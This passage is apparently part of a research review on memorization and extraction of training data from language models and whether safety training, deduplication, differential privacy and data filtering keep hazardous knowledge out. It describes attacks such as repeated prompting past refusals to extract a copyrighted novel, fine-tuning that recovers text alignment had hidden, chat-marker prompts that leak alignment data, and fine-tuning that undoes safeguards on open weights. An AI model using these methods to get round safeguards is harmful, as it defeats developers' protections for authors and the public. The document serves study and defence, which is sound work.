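The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. They tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mostly because an open model had memorized them well, and most runs recovered 10 percent or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get any of the models to continue even the novel's opening.

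GPT-4.1's weights may contain more of the book than its score, the lowest in the table, suggests. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes complied later with a request it had refused. Restarting at the beginning of other chapters could extract more memorized text.

The researchers informed all four companies on September 9, 2025. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

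### Recovering text by further training

Outsiders can't compare ChatGPT with its base model, because OpenAI didn't release the base model. Meta released both the base and assistant versions of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same books, measuring the share of each book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five words. The base model reached 92 percent, and the assistant reached between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the assistant to expand plot summaries into prose, using only novels by Haruki Murakami, and its share rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

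Murakami's novels do not contain the text of other authors' books, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model that text. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and obtained verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. They suggest that Woolf's and Murakami's books were probably in the pre-training data too, and that training on familiar text makes other pre-training text easier to retrieve. They summarize the Llama result by saying that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it".

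Cooper, who has worked on many of the studies described here, rejects the percentages. Five words in a row can match by chance, and researchers normally require about 37. The study also generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, or about a hundred times as much text as the book itself, which allowed many accidental matches to occur. In addition, each prompt contained a summary about half as long as the excerpt, and such a summary can reveal some of the book's wording.

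Liu and colleagues' own figures support part of this criticism. In the experiments on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6 percent of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent in runs of 50 or more. The proportions differ greatly between books. In the GPT-4o tests, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Cooper also says that the study lacks the controls needed to estimate false positives. Liu and colleagues did compare the outputs with unrelated books, and found far fewer matches by chance than in their results. They also excluded phrases of five or more words that appeared in the prompt. When they gave the same kind of summaries to GPT-4o without fine-tuning, the average score was 7.36 percent and no copied run exceeded 26 words. Chance and wording taken from the summaries are therefore unlikely to explain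 all of the results, but a model fine-tuned to expand summaries may use more of their wording than one that was not.

Cooper agrees with the other side on the points that matter most for the second premise. He accepts the long copied runs as genuine extraction and considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. The Llama experiment is good evidence that the assistant still had many of these passages in its weights, but its percentages are a poor guide to how many. Even if the percentages are taken at face value, the fine-tuned assistant didn't return to the base model's level. Safety training may have erased the difference, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out. The premise is therefore well supported if it means that much memorized text survives safety training, but the evidence doesn't show that all of it does.

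### Text from the later stages of training

Safety training also adds text that a model can memorize. Developers write or collect examples for it, and these are often more valuable to competitors than ordinary web pages. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples in two models whose later training data are public. They prompted the models with the formatting markers that open a user's turn. A model associates these markers with data from the later stages of training because they normally appear only in those stages.

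Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning. Memorization seemed negligible when measured by matching characters, but they argue that this measure is too strict for their purpose. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic exercise and its solution but changed some of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice list. The two texts scored 0.70 on this measure, well below the usual threshold of 0.9.

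They therefore used an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The exercise then scored 0.986 out of 1. By this measure, character matching had missed at least nine tenths of the data that could be extracted. The measure also counts some text that isn't memorized as defined earlier, because two exercises of the same type can score high even if the model has learned only the type. But the extracted examples were close enough to the originals to be useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of them, and it performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the real data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

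More surprisingly, Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although it was trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly train a model to repeat the questions. This training raised the probability of the model generating some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers don't know why.

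The method works directly only on open models, because companies control the formatting markers in their own products. The plain-language summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* (ICML 2026) presents the leak mainly as a threat to developers' trade secrets. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports extracting supervised fine-tuning data with a different method, and proposes a defence that it says barely affects the model's performance.

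In *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, Willison (2025) reports that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, to write out a document of about 14,000 tokens on the values and character Anthropic wanted it to have. Weiss first suspected the model had made it up, but when he regenerated the text ten times, the only difference he found was one missing parenthesis. The document also didn't seem to be part of the instructions Anthropic places before every conversation, which suggested that the model had learned it in training.

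On December 2, 2025, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were faithful. In January 2026 Anthropic published a full new version, which it calls Claude's constitution, and said that it uses the constitution at various stages of training. The published text is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

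The case is strong evidence of memorization because Anthropic, the developer, confirmed the source. It is weaker evidence about hiding, because Anthropic wanted Claude to learn the document's content, while the second premise is about content that a developer doesn't want a model to produce.

### Whether hiding is enough

A developer might accept all of this evidence and still reply that hiding an ability is enough, as long as the safeguards around the model are maintained. The company that runs a model decides who may use it, can filter its inputs and outputs, and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. About a hundred million people a week were using ChatGPT in 2023, and the researchers knew of nobody who had noticed how much training data it could produce. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 480 follow-up requests, a pattern that a company could monitor for. Liu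 and colleagues found that Google's output filter blocked some of the book text from Gemini even after fine-tuning.

The comparison is reasonable as long as the company keeps the model on its own servers. How strong the protection must be depends on the harm. A company can respond to a leaked paragraph of a novel by blocking the next one, but a single complete answer about a weapon might already do too much harm. Monitoring also has to detect misuse that its designers have not foreseen, such as the ChatGPT attack.

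This defence fails once a developer publishes the weights, as has happened with Llama and DeepSeek models. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers without the filters and undo its safety training, all without the developer knowing. The developer can't recall or patch the copies.

A company that offers a fine-tuning service still sees the training data and can inspect the results, but it lets customers change the weights that safety training had adjusted. Screening the customers' data may not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which as few as ten hostile examples broke a model's safety training and even harmless data weakened it. Their own fine-tuning used Woolf's novels, which a company would have no obvious reason to reject.

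A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore can't rely on safety training to keep dangerous information from users. It would have to keep that information out of the training data or remove it from the weights afterwards, and researchers disagree about whether current unlearning methods remove information or only hide it, as safety training does.

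## Whether memorized text tells us about hazardous knowledge

The third premise is that what holds for memorized text also holds for hazardous knowledge. This is true when the hazardous item is an exact string, such as a DNA sequence. It is only partly true of facts, because a model may be unable to use a fact in a sentence it recites, or may use a fact even though it can't recite any source for it. Extraction results reveal little about a model's skills, and even less about what it can work out from harmless documents.

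### Strings, facts, skills and conclusions

An exact string is useful only if the model reproduces its characters in the right order with few or no errors. A fact stays the same however people word it. A skill lets a model handle cases that were not in its training data, such as adding two numbers that never appeared together there. An inferred conclusion is one that no training document states but that a model can work out from several of them.

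Most documents involve more than one of these. A phone number is a string, but it becomes private information only when combined with the fact that it belongs to a particular person. A pathogen's published genome is a long string of letters that no paraphrase can replace. A laboratory protocol is a text that a model might recite, but it also contains facts about quantities and temperatures that other papers may report in their own words. Carrying it out also takes skills that written protocols often leave out, such as recognizing why a step has failed. A biology textbook contains thousands of facts that nobody considers dangerous, but a model that has learned them may be able to answer a question the textbook doesn't address.

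Developers can remove leaked information more easily than inferred information. A leaked phone number came from some document, which a developer can delete before training the next model. If a model infers a dangerous answer from a textbook and fifty articles, none of those documents contains the answer, and deleting all fifty-one would also remove knowledge that students and doctors need.

### What the four have in common

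One reason to think memorized text tells us about hazardous knowledge is that training uses the same loss for every token, whether the token belongs to a phone number or to an explanation of how cells divide. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in their GPT-2 study that a language model has to memorize even the spelling of words.

Facts can also stay hidden in ordinary use, as memorized text did in ChatGPT. Researchers who treated models as stores of facts ran into this problem early. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni and colleagues (2019) collected facts in the form of subject, relation and object, and turned each into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ___". They checked how highly a model ranked the right word among those in a fixed list. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) explains that the score is only a lower bound on the facts a model stores,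 because a relation can usually be expressed in more than one way, and a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. Later researchers raised the scores significantly by using more varied prompts. The amount of memorized text that privacy researchers find also depends on the prompt.

Larger models also hold more facts, as well as more memorized text. Morris and colleagues, whose limit of about 3.6 bits per weight for random strings was discussed earlier, cite an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows their procedure with random labels and finds about 0.8 bits per weight. The figures differ by a factor of more than four, but capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights in every case.

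Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 bits per weight, a dangerous string would take up almost none of a model's capacity. A sequence of 10,000 DNA letters holds at most 20,000 bits, because each letter is one of four. It would fill at most 25,000 weights, or about three millionths of a model with 8 billion. A developer therefore can't assume a model is too small to hold such a sequence, but can't tell from capacity which items the model has memorized.

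Morris and colleagues also report a result that counts against the premise. They trained models on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text. With very small training sets, the models could complete every sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for sequences outside the training data. The remaining completions therefore came from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for individual texts has to store what the texts share.

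If so, extraction can decrease while general knowledge increases. The result applies to text without duplicates, and models still memorize passages that occur many times. But a low extraction rate would be weak evidence that a model has learned little biology.

### DNA sequences as memorized strings

For exact strings, researchers can test the premise directly. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Evo 2, a model that generates DNA. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a sequence (A, C, G or T) much as a language model predicts the next token, and its training data contain more than 8.8 trillion letters. Earlier security research on genomic models had studied jailbreaks that produce pathogen-related output and attempts to keep certain sequences out of the training data. Mao and colleagues instead asked a question from privacy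 research, whether the model would reproduce sequences from its training data.

The researchers used training sequences from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and from plasmids, which are small DNA molecules that bacteria carry separately from their main genome. They divided these sequences into two parts. From one part they took passages of 300 or 500 letters, and they had the model continue each passage up to 30 times, for 5,000 letters each time. If at least eight continuations of the same passage were nearly identical, they treated the group as possible memorization and compared it with the other part of the training data.

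Of 888 candidate groups, 85 contained a stretch of at least 500 letters that matched a training sequence with 99 percent identity. The longest matches covered all 5,000 letters. But DNA contains many repeats, and related organisms share long stretches of it, so sequences can match without memorization. When Mao and colleagues discarded repetitive output and required a match with only one record, 22 cases remained, from 14 regions of the data. In half of these, the part of the data that supplied the prompts also contained a near-identical relative of the recovered sequence. When they also excluded cases with slightly more distant relatives (98 percent identity), four remained, from two regions.

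This is thin evidence about how much Evo 2 has memorized, but it shows that extraction works on both DNA and text. The researchers also ran into a problem seen in the GPT-2 study. When they picked the most predictable continuation from each of 27 runs, none matched the training data, and 26 were too repetitive to pass their filters.

All the sequences were public, so the experiment exposed nothing an outsider could not download. The same would be true of a published pathogen genome while the database remained open. Extraction would matter more if a developer trained a model on sequences it kept private, and Mao and colleagues propose using their method to audit such models.

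Safety researchers would also have to judge the output differently. A reliable extraction study needs controls to exclude sequences that Evo 2 composed from its general knowledge of phages, because these false positives didn't come from a particular training record. But a working pathogen sequence is equally dangerous whether the model copied it or composed it, so a safety evaluation would have to count both.

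With that correction, the premise holds for exact strings, including some computer code. Of the 604 memorized texts from GPT-2, 31 were code, and a model could memorize a published program for breaking into computers in the same way. But much other hazardous knowledge does not depend on exact wording.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that can recite a sentence can also use the fact in it. They invented 100,000 people, so that a model could learn about them only from the researchers' training data. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their date and place of birth, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on questions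 about the other half.

When each person had one biography, with the details always in the same order, the models memorized the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet they answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half correctly. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the biographies fixed this. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on these questions rose to 96.6 percent.

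To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, a classifier could identify the employer only just before the employer's name. Earlier in the text, its accuracy was about 2 percent. The model had associated the employer with the preceding sentences instead of the person. When the model had trained on the five varied versions, a classifier could identify nearly all the details before the biography had given any of them.

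The failure depends on how the model is trained. When Allen-Zhu and Li included the questions and answers in the original training instead of adding them afterwards, the model reached 86.6 percent accuracy with a single biography per person. Web text contains many questions with answers and many different descriptions of any well-known subject, so large commercial models learn under conditions closer to those in which the experiment succeeded.

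A model might recite a laboratory protocol that appears on only one web page and still be unable to answer a question about it. If dozens of papers each describe a procedure in their own words, a model might answer questions about it without being able to recite any of the papers. An extraction test would find the memorized web page but miss the model's knowledge of the widely described procedure, which would be more useful to an attacker.

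Carlini and colleagues designed the GPT-2 study to find cases like the single web page. They mentioned the research on models as stores of facts but set general knowledge aside. They acknowledged that text found in many documents can matter too, such as when a company's private documents repeatedly mention an unannounced product.

Privacy researchers concentrated on rare text, which was sensible for studying privacy but makes their sample a poor guide to hazardous facts. A model more easily learns to use a fact that many documents report in different words, even though each wording may occur only once. The extraction results gave safety researchers good reason to suspect that models keep specific facts from their training data, but did not show which of those facts a model could use to answer a question.

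### Recitation, facts and skills in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, tested whether recitation, facts and skills all depend on the same parts of a model, in which case removing one would damage the others. They removed the parts of the weights that seemed to be used mainly for recitation, then measured what the model could still do.

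They identified these parts by their curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Damaging something many documents depend on, such as grammar, sharply raises the average loss, while damaging a single memorized passage hardly affects it because the other documents don't depend on that passage. Low-curvature directions should therefore contain much of what a model has memorized.

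The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo 2 7B and recorded the signals that entered certain weight matrices, along with the error signals that training would send back. For a matrix W they calculated

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ  and  Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ μⱼ

Here vⱼ is a recurring pattern in the incoming signals, uᵢ is a recurring pattern in the error signals, and Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly W connects the two. The numbers μⱼ and λᵢ measure how strong each pattern is across the sample, and their product Πᵢⱼ estimates the curvature. The researchers kept the connections with the highest Πᵢⱼ until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three layers of the model. The edited model kept these shares of its original accuracy:

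| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit removed most of the model's ability to recite memorized text and left logical reasoning almost unharmed. It also worked on text the researchers had not targeted. The model could recite nearly all of a set of memorized historical quotations before the edit and 16.1 percent of them afterwards. After a rival method that trains the model to forget specific passages, it could still recite 60 percent.

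The edit harmed recall of facts less than recitation of memorized text but more than reasoning, and it harmed recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives, among the rarest kinds of fact in one test, dropped by 78 percent relative to the original model. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. If technical knowledge follows the same pattern, this kind of edit would affect obscure details of a procedure much as it affects memorized text, but would leave well-known biology intact.

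Memory and skill aren't fully separate in a model, so an edit aimed at recitation can also damage some skills, such as arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't tell whether the model had memorized such sums or needed specialized parts of the weights for exact calculation.

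The experiment has other limits. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so part of the loss in accuracy may reflect general damage. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as immature and sometimes heavy-handed. The benchmarks covered logic, general knowledge and school mathematics, so they did not measure how well an edited model would plan a laboratory experiment.

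Even so, the result casts doubt on the premise. A model could lose almost all its memorized text and keep most of its ability to reason about a task. That would satisfy a privacy researcher, but a safety researcher would still have to find out whether the model could help an attacker.

### Knowledge that no single document contains

A model might learn to help with a cyberattack from programming textbooks, manuals and discussions of common errors, each of which is harmless. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts after a developer has removed the exploits themselves. They expect removal to be harder when the target is harder to trace to particular training examples. A single record is the easiest to remove, followed by knowledge spread over many documents. Abilities that combine several kinds of knowledge are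 the hardest, because no identifiable set of examples produced them.

This argument is about what models may be able to do, and Barez and colleagues do not test it with an experiment. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports experiments on a simpler version of the problem, in which a developer has deleted every statement of a fact but left indirect evidence in many documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no single training example contained enough information to identify it. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances.

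The researchers used about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city the name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use this knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions about a common food in the hidden city, giving the correct food an average probability of 57 percent even though the wrong choices came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained no distances and the model did not reason in writing, so it must have inferred the location during fine-tuning.

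Another task required combining even more examples. The researchers trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models did not reliably state the right percentage, but those trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave that answer a higher probability. The researchers could correctly identify the coin from these probabilities for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

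These experiments only partly support the objection. The model already knew about Paris from pre-training and had to connect a new name to it. A developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data hopes the model never learns it. The evidence from mathematical functions is closer to that situation. Models learned functions such as x + 883 from pairs of inputs and outputs, and such functions are unlikely to be common in their earlier training data. But these rules are very simple, and the researchers supplied thousands of examples of them. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than chance but performed poorly.

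In 2024 the researchers thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety, because those cases would require much more complex reasoning. That judgement applied to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so it would be unwise to rely on that judgement for later models.

Removing data may still help. If a model has to work out a missing step instead of recalling it, the attacker needs a more capable model. The developer may also be able to spot the reasoning if the model writes it down, though in the hidden-city experiment the model answered without any written reasoning. How much removal helps also depends on the kind of knowledge. Some dangerous procedures may depend on a few unusual details that no one could infer from a textbook, and in those cases removing the documents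 that contain the details could be enough.

An extraction test can't detect a conclusion the model inferred, because there is no training text to compare the output with. To find out whether a model can reach a dangerous conclusion, a developer has to give it that task, or a harmless one of similar difficulty, and see whether it succeeds.

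## Whether privacy defences during training would keep hazardous knowledge out

The fourth premise is that the defences privacy researchers built were a starting point for removing hazardous knowledge. Of the three defences the GPT-2 study recommended for use before or during training, this is true only of filtering the training data by subject, which can keep much hazardous knowledge out of a model. The other two, removing duplicates and training with differential privacy, keep out little of it because a model can still learn what many documents report in different words.

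Carlini and colleagues recommended all three, with reservations. They did not see how to apply differential privacy properly to web text, where one person's contact details may appear on several pages. They also expected any filter to let some private data through, and called filtering a first line of defence.

### Removing duplicates

Web collections contain a lot of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages whose creators had already tried to remove duplicates. Lee and colleagues wrote two programs to remove them more thoroughly. The first deletes extra copies of any passage of at least 50 tokens. It finds the copies by sorting every position in the collection by the text that starts there, which puts identical passages next to each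 other. The second compares the short word sequences in each document to find whole documents that are nearly identical, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original collection and on the two cleaned versions, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, copied passages of 50 tokens or more made up 1.9 percent of the output from the model trained on the original collection, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 percent for the models trained on the cleaned versions. Both of those models predicted new text about as well as the first model or better.

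Removing duplicates has such a large effect because a model's tendency to reproduce a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. When they compared two of Lee and colleagues' models, the one trained without exact duplicates produced about one-twentieth as much training text. They concluded that the attack on GPT-2 had succeeded largely because of duplicates.

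Deleting duplicate passages from training data helps against hazardous knowledge only when the hazard is an exact string, such as a genome copied across several websites. Even then, one copy stays in the data. Lee and colleagues justify the deletion by pointing out that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one of them is copying. If ten laboratories each describe a technique in their own words, all ten descriptions survive. Varied descriptions also allowed Allen-Zhu and Li's models to answer questions about facts instead of only reciting them.

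Developers adopted deduplication early, but concerns about biological weapons still arose in 2025. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper describing an open model, surveyed the larger models known at the time. All except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of deduplication or had too little documentation to tell.

### How differential privacy works

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the exact form of the limit that differential privacy puts on one record's influence. A randomized procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible results,

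Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Here K is the training procedure, and S could be the set of all trained models that would complete a certain person's phone number. If ε is 0, including the record makes no difference to the chance of getting such a model. If ε is 2, including it can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4.

To protect individual records, developers usually calculate separately how each record in a batch of training data would change the model's weights, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, add up the results and then add random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any single record. But if thousands of records push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect is much larger than the noise, and the model learns what they have in common.

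Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn things that do not depend on any one person's data. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that shows that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise, but they would have risen even if the smoker had stayed out of the database, so Dwork and Roth do not count this as a loss of privacy. Differential privacy likewise allows a model to learn a laboratory technique that dozens of papers describe, because the model could learn it without any one of them.

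### Fifty documents instead of one

The definition also gives a limit for groups of records. Suppose that 50 documents describe a dangerous procedure, each counts as one record, and ε is 2. Removing one document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², and removing each further document changes it by at most e² again. For k documents the limit is e^(kε), so for all 50 it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

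A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit this loose has no effect. In the table, a model trained without any of the documents is assumed to have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a particular dangerous answer.

| Documents containing the answer | Largest factor allowed | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | no limit |
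| 50 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | no limit |

If seven training documents contain the answer, the privacy guarantee permits a model that always gives it. With 50 such documents, the guarantee permits this even if a model trained without them would give the answer with a probability of only one in 10⁴⁰.

The calculation gives only an upper bound. The noise might still prevent a model from learning a fact that appears in 50 documents, so measuring the practical effect requires experiments.

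### VaultGemma

Google has trained a language model with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with a billion weights that they trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2. Its ε is at most 2. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document counts as several records. Repeated sequences also count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the guarantee is therefore the same as in the seven-document row of the table. (VaultGemma's guarantee also allows a tiny additional probability, written δ, which would make the limits for groups slightly looser still.)

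The researchers ran the prefix-and-suffix test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10 percent. Every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorized a measurable share.

Random samples contain few of the heavily repeated passages that models memorize most. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for a Gemma 2 model with two billion weights. Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot check how often the passages occurred there. The test also had no control passages to show how many a model could complete without having memorized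 them. Still, the result fits the group calculation, in which protection weakens when text is repeated.

In the blog post *VaultGemma*, two of the developers, Sinha and McKenna (2025), explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but if many sequences contain relevant information, it can generally provide it. Differential privacy could therefore keep out a dangerous detail that only one web page reports. It is less reliable, even for single secrets, if an attacker can tamper with the training data. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that differential privacy stopped a model from writing out such a secret, but an attacker who could measure the model's loss on a list of candidates could still pick out the right one.

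Differential privacy also seems to reduce a model's factual knowledge. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, answered 11.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, answered 39.8 percent. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6 percent. Gemma 3's newer design may explain some of the gap between the two Gemma models, but Carlini and colleagues had already warned in the GPT-2 study that differential privacy keeps models from learning rare material. The effect applies to every subject, so a developer who used differential privacy to keep out obscure facts about pathogens would lose obscure facts about history and medicine too.

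In principle, a developer could treat all the documents on a dangerous subject as one record. The trained model would then have to be nearly the same as one trained without any of them. But the developer would first have to find all those documents, and deleting them would be simpler and cheaper.

### Filtering by subject

The third defence is deleting documents from the training data. In the GPT-2 study, much of the personal information came from websites known for hosting it. Pastebin, where people post text anonymously, was the twelfth most common source in the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommended choosing sources carefully and using programs to find and remove sensitive text, since the collection was too large for people to read.

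Filtering can also be applied to hazardous knowledge because a filter can judge a document by its subject. It can catch ten papers that describe the same technique in different words, whether each occurs once or a hundred times. Google's filters for Gemma 2, which Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues reused for VaultGemma, already remove certain personal information and are also meant to reduce unsafe output.

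Hazardous knowledge is harder to detect than personal information. A phone number has a recognizable format, but a paper on making a virus more transmissible uses much the same vocabulary as a paper on vaccines. The idea of filtering training data came from privacy research and also from researchers who had been removing toxic and abusive text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data keeps hazardous biology knowledge out of a model. The researchers, most of them at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each model processed 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed.

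The filter had two stages. First, the researchers used another language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, and kept the 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in other biology. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. This took little computing power and let more than 90 percent of the collection through without further checks. In the second stage, a small model trained on labelled examples selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The two stages together added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. In their "strong" version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted everything flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the later mixture.

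O'Brien and colleagues measured the result without handling dangerous information by using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without the others in the prompt. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

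| Documents removed | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| All flagged documents | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| All flagged web documents, and those in the later mixture that failed the second stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Only documents that failed the second stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored roughly ten points above guessing, perhaps because they could eliminate implausible answers. Average scores on the general tests changed by less than two points, and some rose. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to the question format, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further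 on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Deduplication alone did not keep hazardous knowledge out of the unfiltered model. The researchers had trained it on a version of the web collection without duplicates, and its score shows that it learned the material anyway.

### Further training and information in the prompt

Filtering has an advantage when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can undo safety training, but they have to teach the model any knowledge that filtering kept out.

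O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the hazardous knowledge by training their models further on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that tries to suppress hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it.

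Ten thousand steps is not a large barrier in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. Producing the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might cost more. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

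Filtering the training data failed as a defence when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model that can search the web might get the information it lacks in the same way. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and abstracts.

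How serious this weakness is depends on how easy the information is to find. If a web search turns it up, the attacker could have read it without the model, though a model may still help by explaining it. Filtering protects best against knowledge that is scattered or hard to find. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even make use of the weakness by giving only approved biologists access to a database of the papers filtered out of its training data.

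The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and added these false versions to the training data, expecting them to confuse the model further. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

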